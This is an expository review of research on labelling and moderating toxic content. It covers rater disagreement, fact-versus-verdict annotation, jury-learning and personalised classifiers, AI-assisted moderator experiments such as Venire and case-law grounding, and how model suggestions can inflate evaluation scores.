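*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Koshy and colleagues later tested the model behind Venire on these data.

Only 15% of the comments got the same rating from all five of their raters. People would probably disagree less over an ordinary thread, since the researchers chose comments that were likely to split opinion. Ratings of "slightly" and "moderately" also count as a disagreement on the five-point scale.

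The survey's more useful result is about which people flag more comments. Kumar and colleagues modelled how each recorded trait was related to the odds that someone would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, holding the person's other recorded traits constant. The last column below converts their odds into percentages for a hypothetical case where the comparison person flags 30% of comments.

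| Rater | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

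The odds of flagging a comment did not differ significantly between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals. But groups that flag at the same rate can still disagree about which comments to flag. If a conservative and a liberal each flagged 30% of the comments, with none in common, the model would show no difference between them. Likewise, the high rates among religious and LGBTQ+ raters don't show that the two groups object to the same things.

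Participants also often rated comments as toxic without wanting them hidden or removed. They said they would personally prefer not to see 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. About 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they rated from a platform, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

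Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food, or include less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. To label photographs of meals, a developer could ask people whether each feature is present and count a meal as a violation if they say yes to any. The developer could instead show people the rule and ask whether the meal breaks it. The rule depends only on the three features, so both methods should give the same answer.

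*Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) tested this in four settings: meals, a dress code, a building's rules about dogs, and a forum's rules about comments. Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people labelled each item under each version of the question, and nobody answered both versions for the same setting.

Answers to the factual questions implied more violations in all four settings. The average absolute gap between the two groups was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Part of this gap is due to chance. If 80% of a population would call an item a violation, two random groups of 20 people answering the same question will differ by about 10 points on average. The signed gap is better evidence, because chance differences cancel out across 2,000 items. It was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and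 20 for meals and dogs.

So the effect is real but smallest in the setting closest to moderation. The researchers also tested each item separately, and the two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone could be expected to produce differences on up to 5% of items. When they told the factual group that the purpose was to find out whether comments were "respectful", the figure for comments rose to about 10%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

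False positives may partly explain why people who report a feature in a meal decline to call the meal a violation. If people wrongly say yes to an absent feature 5% of the time, and a rule has three features, their answers will imply a violation 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the time when there is none. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who were judging the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. It also made no difference whether the researchers asked about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether people gave the verdict before or after the facts.

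The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. A mistaken verdict could get somebody into trouble, while a mistake about whether a skirt is short only misdescribes a photograph. Under the decision rule that Gans starts from, the verdict has a higher threshold because a false positive does more harm. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment didn't measure the harm from either kind of mistake.

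The difference between the labels carried over to models trained on them. The researchers trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the verdicts, then tested both against verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels called too many items violations. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy, on average, by about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels at random or discarding at least half of the training data. For comments, the size of the loss is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs.

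Whether those models were too harsh depends on what counts as correct. If a model is meant to predict what moderators would decide, the verdicts are the right target, and a developer who asks raters "does this comment contain an insult?" will get a stricter model than the moderators want. But if a written policy bans every comment with a given feature, lenient raters may be granting exceptions that the policy doesn't allow. The paper favors verdicts as the target but leaves open whether people judge best by settling the facts first or by reaching a verdict and then justifying it.

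### Do stricter instructions find an answer or impose one?

Instructions can also leave raters more or less room for their own views. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished two annotation paradigms. A descriptive paradigm invites raters to answer according to their own beliefs, so that the dataset records how beliefs vary. A prescriptive paradigm asks raters to apply a detailed policy whether or not they agree with it, so that the dataset records a single interpretation. *Judging facts, judging norms* summarises their experiment as examining how labels changed with the instructions.

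This distinction cuts across the one between facts and verdicts. Four questions about the "typical Marxist" comment show how:

| | The rater's own view | The policy's view |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the comment | Do you find this insulting? | Is this an insult as the guidelines define one? |
| The verdict | Should this come down? | Does this break Rule 2? |

*Judging facts, judging norms* puts both of Röttger and colleagues' paradigms in the top row because neither has raters judge directly whether a post breaks a policy.

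Prescriptive instructions aim to raise agreement among raters, but higher agreement isn't evidence that the labels are closer to the right answer, because opposite instructions can produce the same agreement. Suppose half of a group of raters call "typical Marxist" an insult, and the team then adds a guideline that any political label aimed at another user counts as an insult. If the raters follow it, agreement on the comment rises to nearly 100%. It would rise just as far if the guideline said that political labels never count.

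A stricter instruction can still reflect a rule that already existed. The moderators may have settled the question of political labels years ago and never told the raters, who then disagreed because they didn't know the policy. The team can check this by asking several experienced moderators, separately and before anyone drafts the instruction, what the policy requires. If they agree, the instruction states an existing rule, but if they split as the raters did, whoever writes it is making the rule. Somebody has to do that, and there is nothing wrong with it, but the team should know that it is making a policy decision.

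Stricter wording may also fail to make raters agree. Gordon and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which giving raters a definition did little to improve agreement.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose a way to find where instructions go wrong before anyone settles on final labels. Experts wanted to sort sentences from commercial documents by the kind of benefit each one promises a buyer: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, or obligation and safety. The experts wrote nine yes/no questions, three for each category, and several raters answered all nine for every sentence.

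For each question, the test excludes sentences where too few raters said yes, then checks whether the votes on the remaining sentences are close to unanimous. Without this exclusion, a question about a rare feature would look reliable because everyone agrees that the feature is usually absent, as with the English hate-speech posts. The test also counts the sentences that trigger more than one category. In this case, a few questions produced most of the split votes, and nearly half of the sentences that triggered any category triggered at least two.

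Better wording might fix a vague question, but it won't help when a sentence belongs in two categories, such as one that promises both lower costs and safer work. Telling raters to choose one category only breaks the tie. Toxic comments present the same problem. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, of the comments that all five raters found toxic, only 0.4% got the same set of categories, such as insult or threat, from all five.

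Rair and colleagues caution that a persistently split vote in their test might mean either that a question is vague or that reasonable people answer it differently. A moderation team could learn more by asking each rater both what the guidelines require for a comment and what the rater would decide if it were up to them. If raters agree about what the guidelines require but would decide otherwise themselves, the policy is imposing an answer.

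### Models that predict each rater

If a dataset keeps each rater's answers, a developer can train a model to predict individuals instead of the majority, but someone still has to choose whose predicted answers count. In the earlier example, a comment insults a fifth of a site's users, and 90% of that group and 40% of everyone else would remove it. Even a model that predicted every user's answer correctly would not settle whether the site should remove the comment.

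| Whose answers count | Result |
|---|---|
| All users equally | A tie, with 50% for removal |
| A jury with half its seats reserved for the insulted group | Remove, with 65% support on average |
| The insulted group alone | Remove, with 90% support |
| Each user for themselves | Hide the comment from half of the users |

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) leave this choice to whoever runs the system. Their model, trained on Kumar and colleagues' survey, predicts how each rater would rate a new comment from 0 to 4, based on the text and the rater's identity and demographic details. The operator specifies a jury of, say, twelve people by allotting seats to groups. The system draws many juries that fit this specification, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the verdict of the median jury. It also reports how often other juries would have decided differently,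 and the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict.

The number of jury seats a group holds can change the decision. As an invented example, suppose a comment is removed as toxic if the jury's average rating is above 1, and the model predicts a rating of 1.6 for members of one group and 0.8 for everybody else. If the group has three of the twelve seats, the average is exactly 1.0 and the comment stays up. With four seats, the average is about 1.07 and the comment is removed.

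An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding demographic details reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the rater's identity as well reduced it to 0.61, so most of the gain came from knowing the individual rather than their demographic groups. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Adding both demographic details and identity reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

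In jury learning, a prediction about a person is correct if it matches the rating that person gave, and a verdict is correct if it matches what the chosen jury would have said. On 550 real groups of ten raters, the predicted average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, which had no information about who was in each group. Neither test measures whether the operator picked the right jury.

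Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 they could analyse gave people who weren't white a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the original raters, and gave non-binary people 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, which is a good reason to consider who the raters are but doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The jurors don't discuss anything, so none of them can point out a fact that the others have missed.

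*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that selects the jury itself, because an operator's own background might bias the choice. One part of the system predicts which demographic group a text might harm. Another predicts how individual raters would score the text, using their demographic details and answers to a short survey about their experiences online. The system then reports the predicted ratings of that group's members. Its predictions are judged against the ratings that members of the targeted group gave, and it predicted their combined ratings 22% better than a baseline that used no information about the raters.

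The survey answers were as informative as demographic details. Either one alone reduced the error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and both together reduced it to 0.69. A platform could therefore learn a lot about a rater without asking about their race or sexuality.

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for deferring to the targeted group: its members suffer the harm, and they are more likely to understand it. The second reason is strongest when judging a comment depends on a fact, such as the meaning of a coded slur. The first is a claim about fairness. It applies even when everyone understands the comment, but it is more contestable. For example, somebody on r/ChangeMyView might post a serious argument against a religion, and the system could treat believers as the targeted group. Kumar and colleagues found that people to whom religion is very important flag more comments in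 general. If believers alone decide, the community may lose arguments that it exists to host. So the majority can be wrong about what a comment means, but we can't say it is wrong about whether the comment should stay without a view about who ought to decide.

Predicting each rater's labels separately works badly when some raters have labelled very little. In the Nigerian Pidgin data that Belay and colleagues used, one rater had labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676. They therefore group raters who tend to agree. They compute kappa for each pair of raters on the posts both have labelled, then use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the raters into a few groups, usually three. The model learns to predict each group's majority label, and a vote across these predictions gives the final answer.

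On 11 of the 15 datasets with enough raters to group, voting among models of groups beat voting among models of single raters. The gains over ordinary majority training look larger but deserve less weight. For the Pidgin posts, which raters had marked as positive, negative or neutral, the best grouped model scored 71.8 and the majority model 23.5. These are macro F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label and average the results across labels. Since 55% of the posts were negative, a program that always answered "negative" would have scored about 24. The majority model had evidently learned almost nothing, so beating it is weak evidence that grouping helps. Some scores also differ between the paper's tables.

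Belay and colleagues count an answer as correct when it matches the majority label of all the original raters. Their test therefore treats minority views as errors, even though their method preserves those views during training. The method may be a good way to predict majority labels from incomplete data, but this test can't show whether it represents the raters who disagreed with the majority.

### Personal filters and the law

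A platform can avoid choosing a jury by giving each user their own filter. The simplest version keeps one classifier but lets each user have a personal threshold. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, and compared the results with what people had said they would rather not see. The filter was right 37% of the time with one shared threshold and 68% of the time with personal thresholds.

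That comparison overstates the benefit of personal thresholds. Only 35% of the comments that the shared filter hid were ones people wanted hidden, and its accuracy was 37%, which together imply that it hid nearly everything. A filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers also seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 or so comments, which makes any threshold look better than it would on new ones. A threshold can only make a filter stricter or more lenient, so it can't help a user who minds threats but not swearing if the classifier ranks swearing above threats.

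Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization up to a Point*, built filters that can differ in this way. They trained a model on the same survey data with a separate output for each rater, and compared it with a model trained on majority labels. They first scored predictions against each user's own labels, and the personalised model did better, with a macro F1 of 0.75 against 0.69.

The researchers then applied a second standard, the law. The EU's Digital Services Act relies on an earlier EU decision that makes it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Nobody had labelled a dataset by that definition, so they used HateCheck, a test set with 2,563 plainly hateful sentences and 1,165 harmless ones, many of which resemble the hateful ones.

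| Model | Share of hateful sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 94% |
| Personalised, all users | 84% |
| Personalised, the 155 most tolerant users | 42% |

HateCheck is only a rough substitute for the law. The paper's opening example is a hateful sentence about women, a group the legal definition doesn't mention. A court would also consider where and how somebody said something.

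It is also unclear how well the 42% reflects what those 155 people want. They were called "extreme" because they passed many comments that most raters called toxic, but each user had labelled only about two dozen comments, and Kumar and colleagues' sampling had avoided most of the worst material. The model had to predict how someone would react to a death threat from their tolerance of rudeness. For most of these users, it labelled every comment in the survey's test set "not hateful", and a user might well be horrified by what such a filter let through.

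As a remedy, Moscato and colleagues tested a second classifier that can override the personal one. They used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, with a prompt based on the legal definition, and it caught 99.6% of HateCheck's hateful sentences. When it is confident enough that a comment is illegal, the system treats the comment as hateful, whatever the personal classifier predicts. At a confidence threshold of 85 out of 100, this changed at least one decision on the survey comments for 33% of users. The combined system matched the user's own labels better than the personal classifier alone for 17% of users and worse for 16%. The match could improve because the personal classifier had sometimes predicted the user's labels wrongly.

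The researchers call this match "user welfare" and conclude that enforcing the law lowers it very little. The conclusion may be right, but their measure treats any rating above "not at all toxic" as a wish to have the comment moderated. People in the survey wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments they rated above that level. Kumar and colleagues asked every rater whether they would want to see each comment, and those answers would have been a better measure of what users gain or lose from a filter.

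## Experiments with AI help for moderators

Seeing a model's prediction may change what a moderator decides. Researchers can detect such a change by showing the prediction to some moderators and hiding it from others, but the change may not be a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, explain what an experiment needs before researchers can use it to conclude that a decision was bad.

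### When is a decision bad?

They start by defining a decision problem, which has four main parts. A study of people booking flights illustrates them:

- The state is an uncertain fact that determines how well each choice turns out. Here it is whether the flight leaves late.
- The signal is the information that participants see, such as the flight's details and an AI's prediction.
- The actions are the choices open to them, which are to book the flight or not.
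- The scoring rule gives a score to every combination of action and state.

Participants also need to know how signals and states go together, for example how often flights leave late when the AI predicts that they will. They can then work out q(θ), the probability of each state θ given what they have seen. The best response is the action a with the highest expected score:

best response = the a that maximises Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ),

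where S is the scoring rule and the sum runs over the possible states.

Suppose booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late, while not booking scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is late. With these scores, people should book whenever the chance of a late departure is below 36%. Someone who books when that chance is 20% and then waits five hours at the airport made a good decision and had bad luck. Someone who never learned the scores could not have worked out the 36% threshold, so a researcher who marks them down for missing it is testing whether they guessed the researcher's goal.

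If participants do have this information, researchers can then ask why a participant lost points. They may have started with the wrong expectations, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or drawn the right conclusion but chosen the wrong action.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published from 2018 to 2021, against this definition. Seven dealt with perceptions, emotions or tastes, such as reactions to music recommendations, and fell outside the framework. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. But only ten of them gave participants enough information to find the best response, and three of those ten did so in just some conditions. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them.

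These figures don't mean that the participants decided well. A randomised experiment that doesn't meet this standard can still show that an AI changed people's accuracy, but it can't show that they used the information irrationally.

### Moderation as a decision problem

A moderation experiment has no state to score decisions against until researchers choose a standard of correctness. Without one, it resembles the seven studies that fell outside the framework, and researchers can't say whether moderators relied on the AI appropriately. Guo and colleagues note that researchers typically define appropriate reliance as following an AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. Suppose a model recommends removing the "typical Marxist" comment and a moderator approves the comment. If the standard is the moderator's own preference, the moderator was right to reject the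 recommendation. If the standard is the team's majority view, and most of the team would remove the comment, the moderator relied on the model too little.

Here is one way to write out the problem with the majority view as the state:

| Part of the problem | Moderation version |
|---|---|
| State | Whether most of the team would remove the comment, voting separately and without seeing a forecast |
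| Signal | The comment, its context and a forecast of the majority's view |
| Actions | Approve, remove or call a panel |
| Scoring rule | 1 if the outcome matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't, minus the cost of any panel |

Suppose a moderator reads a comment and thinks there is a 40% chance that most of the team would remove it. The forecast is "remove". The moderator knows that the model makes this forecast for 80% of the comments that the majority would remove and for 30% of those it would keep. If the model's errors are unrelated to the moderator's own, the odds that the majority would remove the comment are

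(0.4/0.6) × (0.8/0.3) = 1.78,

or a probability of 64%. Removing the comment has an expected score of 0.64 and approving it 0.36. If a panel would match the majority 85% of the time and costs 0.1, it has an expected score of 0.75, so the moderator should call one. At a cost of 0.25, the panel's score falls to 0.60 and the moderator should simply remove the comment.

If the state were instead the moderator's own settled preference, and the moderator preferred to keep the comment, the best response would be to approve it regardless of the forecast. If researchers don't tell moderators which problem they are solving, some will try to match the team and others will vote by their own preference. The researchers could easily mistake that difference for too much or too little reliance on the AI.

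Guo and colleagues find faults in the usual definition even where a standard exists. In the example, a moderator who follows the forecast without a panel will disagree with the majority 36% of the time. The usual definition counts each of those cases as over-reliance, although removing the comment was more likely to match the majority than keeping it. The definition can also produce contradictions. When people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers who apply the definition often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations.

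Their alternative measures performance on a scale. The bottom is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The top is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two case by case. If the person alone matches the majority on 70% of comments, the AI on 75% and the ideal decision-maker on 85%, then a moderator who reaches 77% with the AI's help has achieved a fifth of the possible gain. All of these scores depend on using the majority as the standard.

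### Which cases should go to a panel?

Koshy and colleagues also scored decisions against a majority when they tested Venire. Venire forecasts each moderator's vote and uses the forecasts to calculate the share of the team likely to favour removal and the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree.

The researchers first simulated panels with the toxicity data, in which each comment has five ratings. They picked one rating at random as the first moderator's decision. If the comment went to a panel, they drew a second rating, and then a third if the first two differed. They counted the decision as consistent if it matched the majority of all five raters.

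The best way to choose comments for panels was to compare the first moderator's decision with the model's prediction of the majority's decision. If the moderator removes a comment that the model predicts 90% of raters would keep, that comment gets high priority for panel review. With this method, sending just over 30% of comments to panels gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them.

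The researchers then tried a more realistic task, in which 34 paid workers applied Rule 2 to real r/ChangeMyView comments. Each training comment had only one label, as in a moderation log. About 60% of comments had to go to panels to get nearly the full benefit. A panel needs at least one extra vote, so moderators would cast at least 1.6 votes per comment on average, compared with 1.3 on the toxicity data and 2 if every comment went to a panel. Koshy and colleagues didn't establish how much of the difference between the two tasks came from the single labels, the smaller dataset or the task itself.

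It seems natural to give panels the comments on which the team is most divided, but Koshy and colleagues found that this did not seem to improve consistency. The arithmetic for five raters helps explain why, assuming that a panel consists of three different raters:

| Split among the five raters | One rater matches the majority | A panel matches the majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | None |
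| 4–1 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| 3–2 | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

On a comment with a 3–2 split, a panel may include both members of the minority. Out of 100 such comments, panels would correct 20 first decisions and wrongly overturn 10. With a 4–1 split, they would correct 20 and wrongly overturn none. Only the lone dissenter's decisions need correcting in a 4–1 split, and comparing the first decision with the forecast majority is a good way to find them.

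By this arithmetic, using panels on the most divided comments should still help a little. The paper's statements on this point do not quite agree, since it also says that every method improved consistency more than choosing comments at random did.

The simulation also overstates the benefit of panels, because the panel members are among the five people whose majority defines the right answer. In a large team that splits 80 to 20, a random panel of three matches the majority 90% of the time, 10 points more than a single moderator. The table shows twice that gain for the same split.

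When moderators are divided over a comment, sending it to a panel also lets them discover the disagreement and discuss the rule. Panels chosen by predicted disagreement uncovered more disagreements than random panels. The final version of Venire therefore recommends a panel when it predicts a close split, as well as when it predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered.

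Koshy and colleagues also compared the model's predictions of disagreement with people's. They asked the paid workers whether at least five of six other raters would agree about each comment, and offered ten cents for each correct answer. The workers and the model were each right 62% of the time. Someone who always predicted agreement would have been right about 61% of the time, because the paper's precision and recall figures imply that raters were closely split on about 39% of the comments. The workers were strangers to one another, and experienced moderators may be better at predicting their own colleagues' judgements.

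Panels could still help on this task because the best method depends on forecasting the majority's decision rather than disagreement. The model matched the majority on 77% of the Rule 2 comments, compared with about 54% for always answering "violation".

### How six moderators used Venire

Six moderators from other Reddit communities then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each. They pretended to be new to r/ChangeMyView and thought aloud while judging comments that readers had reported under Rule 2. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered a panel when the forecast contradicted their decision, but only two did so because it predicted that the team would be split. One wanted panels as a guard against bias, after noticing a reluctance to remove comments by people they disagreed with.

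Four of the moderators also decided against starting a panel when the forecast agreed with them, because they saw no point in making work for others. That is often sensible. If a moderator has a 70% chance of matching the majority, and an independent forecast that is right 75% of the time agrees, the chance rises to 88%. But if the moderator and the forecast have both missed the same sarcastic remark, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and nobody else will look at the comment.

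Three moderators said the forecasts didn't sway their own preference for removing or approving a comment, and two tried to make up their minds before looking at them. Koshy and colleagues take this as a sign that the system worked as intended, but admit that the moderators could have been biased without realising it. People are often poor judges of what influenced them, and this study had no group that worked without forecasts.

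A better, simple experiment would be to hide Venire's forecasts on a random half of the comments and record how often votes matched them. If votes matched 70% of the hidden forecasts and 80% of the visible ones, showing the forecasts would have changed about one vote in ten. That shift might help a moderator who decides alone, but it would make panel votes less independent.

### Trusting the model in some places, and following precedent

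Venire offers a forecast for each case, whereas the system tested in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) has people decide in advance where to trust a model. A person writes a list of keywords, and the model acts on a comment only if the comment contains a keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic. The keyword "you" did well as a delegation rule on Wikipedia comments, because the model was good at telling when "you" was part of an attack. Reddit's AutoModerator, by contrast, can report every comment that contains a keyword, which would be absurd for a word as common as "you".

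The researchers recruited 240 workers on Mechanical Turk, and each wrote at least ten rules. Some worked with comments from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the model's training data, and others with comments from Reddit. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that the dataset labelled toxic. Delegation rules had higher precision than the model alone on both sites. They also had higher precision than plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. The model alone was weak on Reddit, where about two in five of its reports were wrong even when it reported only comments it scored above 0.93.

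The existing labels in the two datasets determined what counted as "toxic", so no moderation team decided what was correct. The Wikipedia labels mark attacks and the Reddit labels mark hate speech. Some of the model's trouble on Reddit may therefore have come from being tested on a different question.

The experiment also shows why Hullman and colleagues want researchers to reward and judge people by the same rule. Lai and colleagues paid a bonus based on the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones. A keyword that reported 1,000 comments, 600 of them toxic, would add 200 to a worker's total, while one that reported 100, 90 of them toxic, would add only 80 despite its much higher precision. A worker who chose the first keyword would be responding sensibly to the bonus but would look worse on precision. Lai and colleagues also reported results for the bonus, and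 delegation again beat plain keywords on Wikipedia but not on Reddit.

Some workers also saw a list of the words that the model relied on most often. The list helped them write rules faster, and their rules overlapped more with it. But on Reddit, their rules as a set were less precise than those of workers who saw only the model's predictions. The list included common words that were poor guides to toxicity on that site.

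Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, gave people past decisions to work from instead of a prediction or a list of words. Their method works as follows:

1. A computer finds the 15 past comments most similar in meaning to the new one.
2. A person, or a language model, marks which of them are relevant precedents.
3. The system adopts the most common decision among the marked precedents. If there is a tie, the most similar precedent among the tied decisions settles it.

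They compared this with showing people or language models the written guidelines. The tests covered three Reddit communities and two groups of people who had rated comments for toxicity. Precedents gave significantly higher accuracy in four of the five tests, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose them and by 21 to 33 points when GPT-4 Turbo did. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask others to judge their personal conflicts.

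| System | What counted as correct |
|---|---|
| Venire, in simulations | The majority among a comment's raters |
| Conditional delegation | The existing labels in the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets |
| Case law grounding, on Reddit | The decision that the community's moderators had actually made |
| Case law grounding, for toxicity | The average rating of the relevant group, rounded to a whole number |

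For the Reddit tests, the standard strongly favours precedent. Suppose a community's rules ban self-promotion, but its moderators have always let small game developers post their own work. Someone who reads the rules carefully will remove such a post and lose a point, while someone who follows precedent will keep it and gain one. The precedents may reveal an exception that the community wants or repeat an old mistake, but the accuracy score is the same in both cases.

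Chen and Zhang also asked people to make their own decisions after seeing the precedents. In the four tests where following precedent had been more accurate than following the guidelines, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than guideline-based ones. So the gain depended on making the precedents binding. This may be because people compare cases well but apply their conclusions inconsistently, or because they sometimes had good reason to depart from precedent, which the scoring counts as an error.

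The size of the gains on Reddit is also uncertain, because people judged only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus and 20 from r/Games. Still, past decisions plausibly contain a lot of information that guidelines leave out. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) scored models against Reddit moderators' removals from 2016 and 2017. On r/anime, a small model trained on the community's own record achieved an F1 score of 75.5, against 33.0 for GPT-4o without such training. On r/ChangeMyView, the scores were 91.8 and 74.9.

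These scores show that the smaller model learned how individual moderators behaved, not which removals most of the team would have supported. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, warns that treating disputed cases like straightforward ones could hide a system's weaknesses.

### When the model's suggestions become the answer key

In a judgement task, showing people a forecast can change the answer it is supposed to predict, whereas forecasting that a flight will be late does not delay the flight.

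In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 paid annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose all the labels that applied to each excerpt from a list of 20, which included "mistrust or skepticism" and "basing decisions on data". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

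One group worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted. Without help, a majority of annotators accepted 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. This rose to between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators accepted was 8% without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

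The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against both sets of human answers. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose only because the assisted answers were closer to them. Llama 3.1 made suggestions to another group, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 for the same reason.

This circularity can also make the worse of two models look better. Suppose a team judges 100 comments without help. Model A matches the team's majority answer on 70 of them and Model B on 80. If the team had seen A's suggestions, it would have switched to A's answer on 15 of the 30 comments where it disagreed with A. A would then score 85. If B had matched the team's original answer on all 15, B's score would fall to 65.

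Suggestions can affect research findings as well as scores. The majority applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts without help, and to 19 with a list of GPT-4's suggestions. A health department reading the second set of results would think that far more residents had based their vaccine decisions on data.

The assisted answers may be better, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. The task was complicated, and somebody choosing among 20 labels could easily overlook one that GPT-4 noticed. If so, the score of 0.47 was too low and the suggestions helped people correct real omissions. Annotators who had help felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that tested their understanding. They didn't work faster either, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

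Researchers could test whether the suggestions had corrected omissions by showing both sets of answers to people who know the community well, without revealing which set had AI help. If these reviewers accepted the added labels and agreed that the first group had missed them, that would be good evidence of omissions. Their verdict would still be a judgement, but GPT-4's suggestions wouldn't have shaped it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might also be less easily influenced than paid crowdworkers, but their experiment didn't test this.

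Over-reliance on a model's suggestions is easier to see when a task has an agreed answer. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites an earlier study in which suggested labels made annotators less accurate when the model was wrong. In a judgement task, over-reliance can look like success, because the annotators agree with the model and with one another.

Agreement among annotators is therefore a poor test for this kind of influence. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which presents a hate-speech dataset, reports a kappa of 0.59 when annotators saw hints from a model and 0.57 when they labelled 500 new items without hints. It concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. But kappa doesn't measure how far the annotators moved towards the model's labels. They could all have moved together, or different people could have changed their answers on different items,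 without much effect on kappa. The same annotators had also worked with hints before, so they may already have learned to label as the model does. A better comparison would give similar items to two randomly assigned groups, one with hints and one without, and measure how often each group matched the model.

A model can influence a test even if annotators never see its answers. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring facts about speakers from text, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find items where the model's answers differed from the original labels. People relabelled a set with many of these items, and the researchers then tested Claude and other models on it. The first annotators worked without seeing any model's answers, which avoids the effect that Schroeder and colleagues found. But the selection can still distort Claude's score. The test contains unusually many of Claude's mistakes if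 the original labels were mostly right, and unusually many of its correct answers if they were mostly wrong. The researchers warn readers to treat Claude's scores with caution for this reason.

Venire could have the same problem as soon as a community adopted it. Koshy and colleagues suggest retraining the model on panel votes, which would give it several labels per comment instead of one. If the forecasts had influenced those votes, the new model would learn partly from its predecessor, and its accuracy would appear to rise. They also mention that a community could avoid this by leaving the forecasts switched off until moderators had sent enough cases to panels by themselves. But those would mostly be cases that somebody found difficult, so they would be a poor test of the model's accuracy on the whole queue.

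A team could instead set aside a random sample of comments and have several moderators judge each one before anyone sees a forecast. With 200 comments and a model that matches the majority on 75% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. That is precise enough to detect inflation as large as Schroeder and colleagues found. The team would have to keep those votes out of the model's training data and draw a new sample whenever its rules or members changed.

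## Evidence from moderation and selection systems in use

A team can measure how consistently it moderates by having two members judge the same comments separately. When Koshy and colleagues built Venire, they knew of only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree, both in large Reddit communities.

### How often working moderators disagree

*Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019) combined a survey about moderation with a labelling task. This is the audit with the 23% disagreement rate mentioned earlier, and the Venire paper gives its kappa as 0.46. Together, the two figures imply that agreement by chance would have been about 57%. *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse* (Lucas, 2019), a thesis on the same subject, describes a Reddit science community whose moderators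 try to maintain a high scientific standard of discussion.

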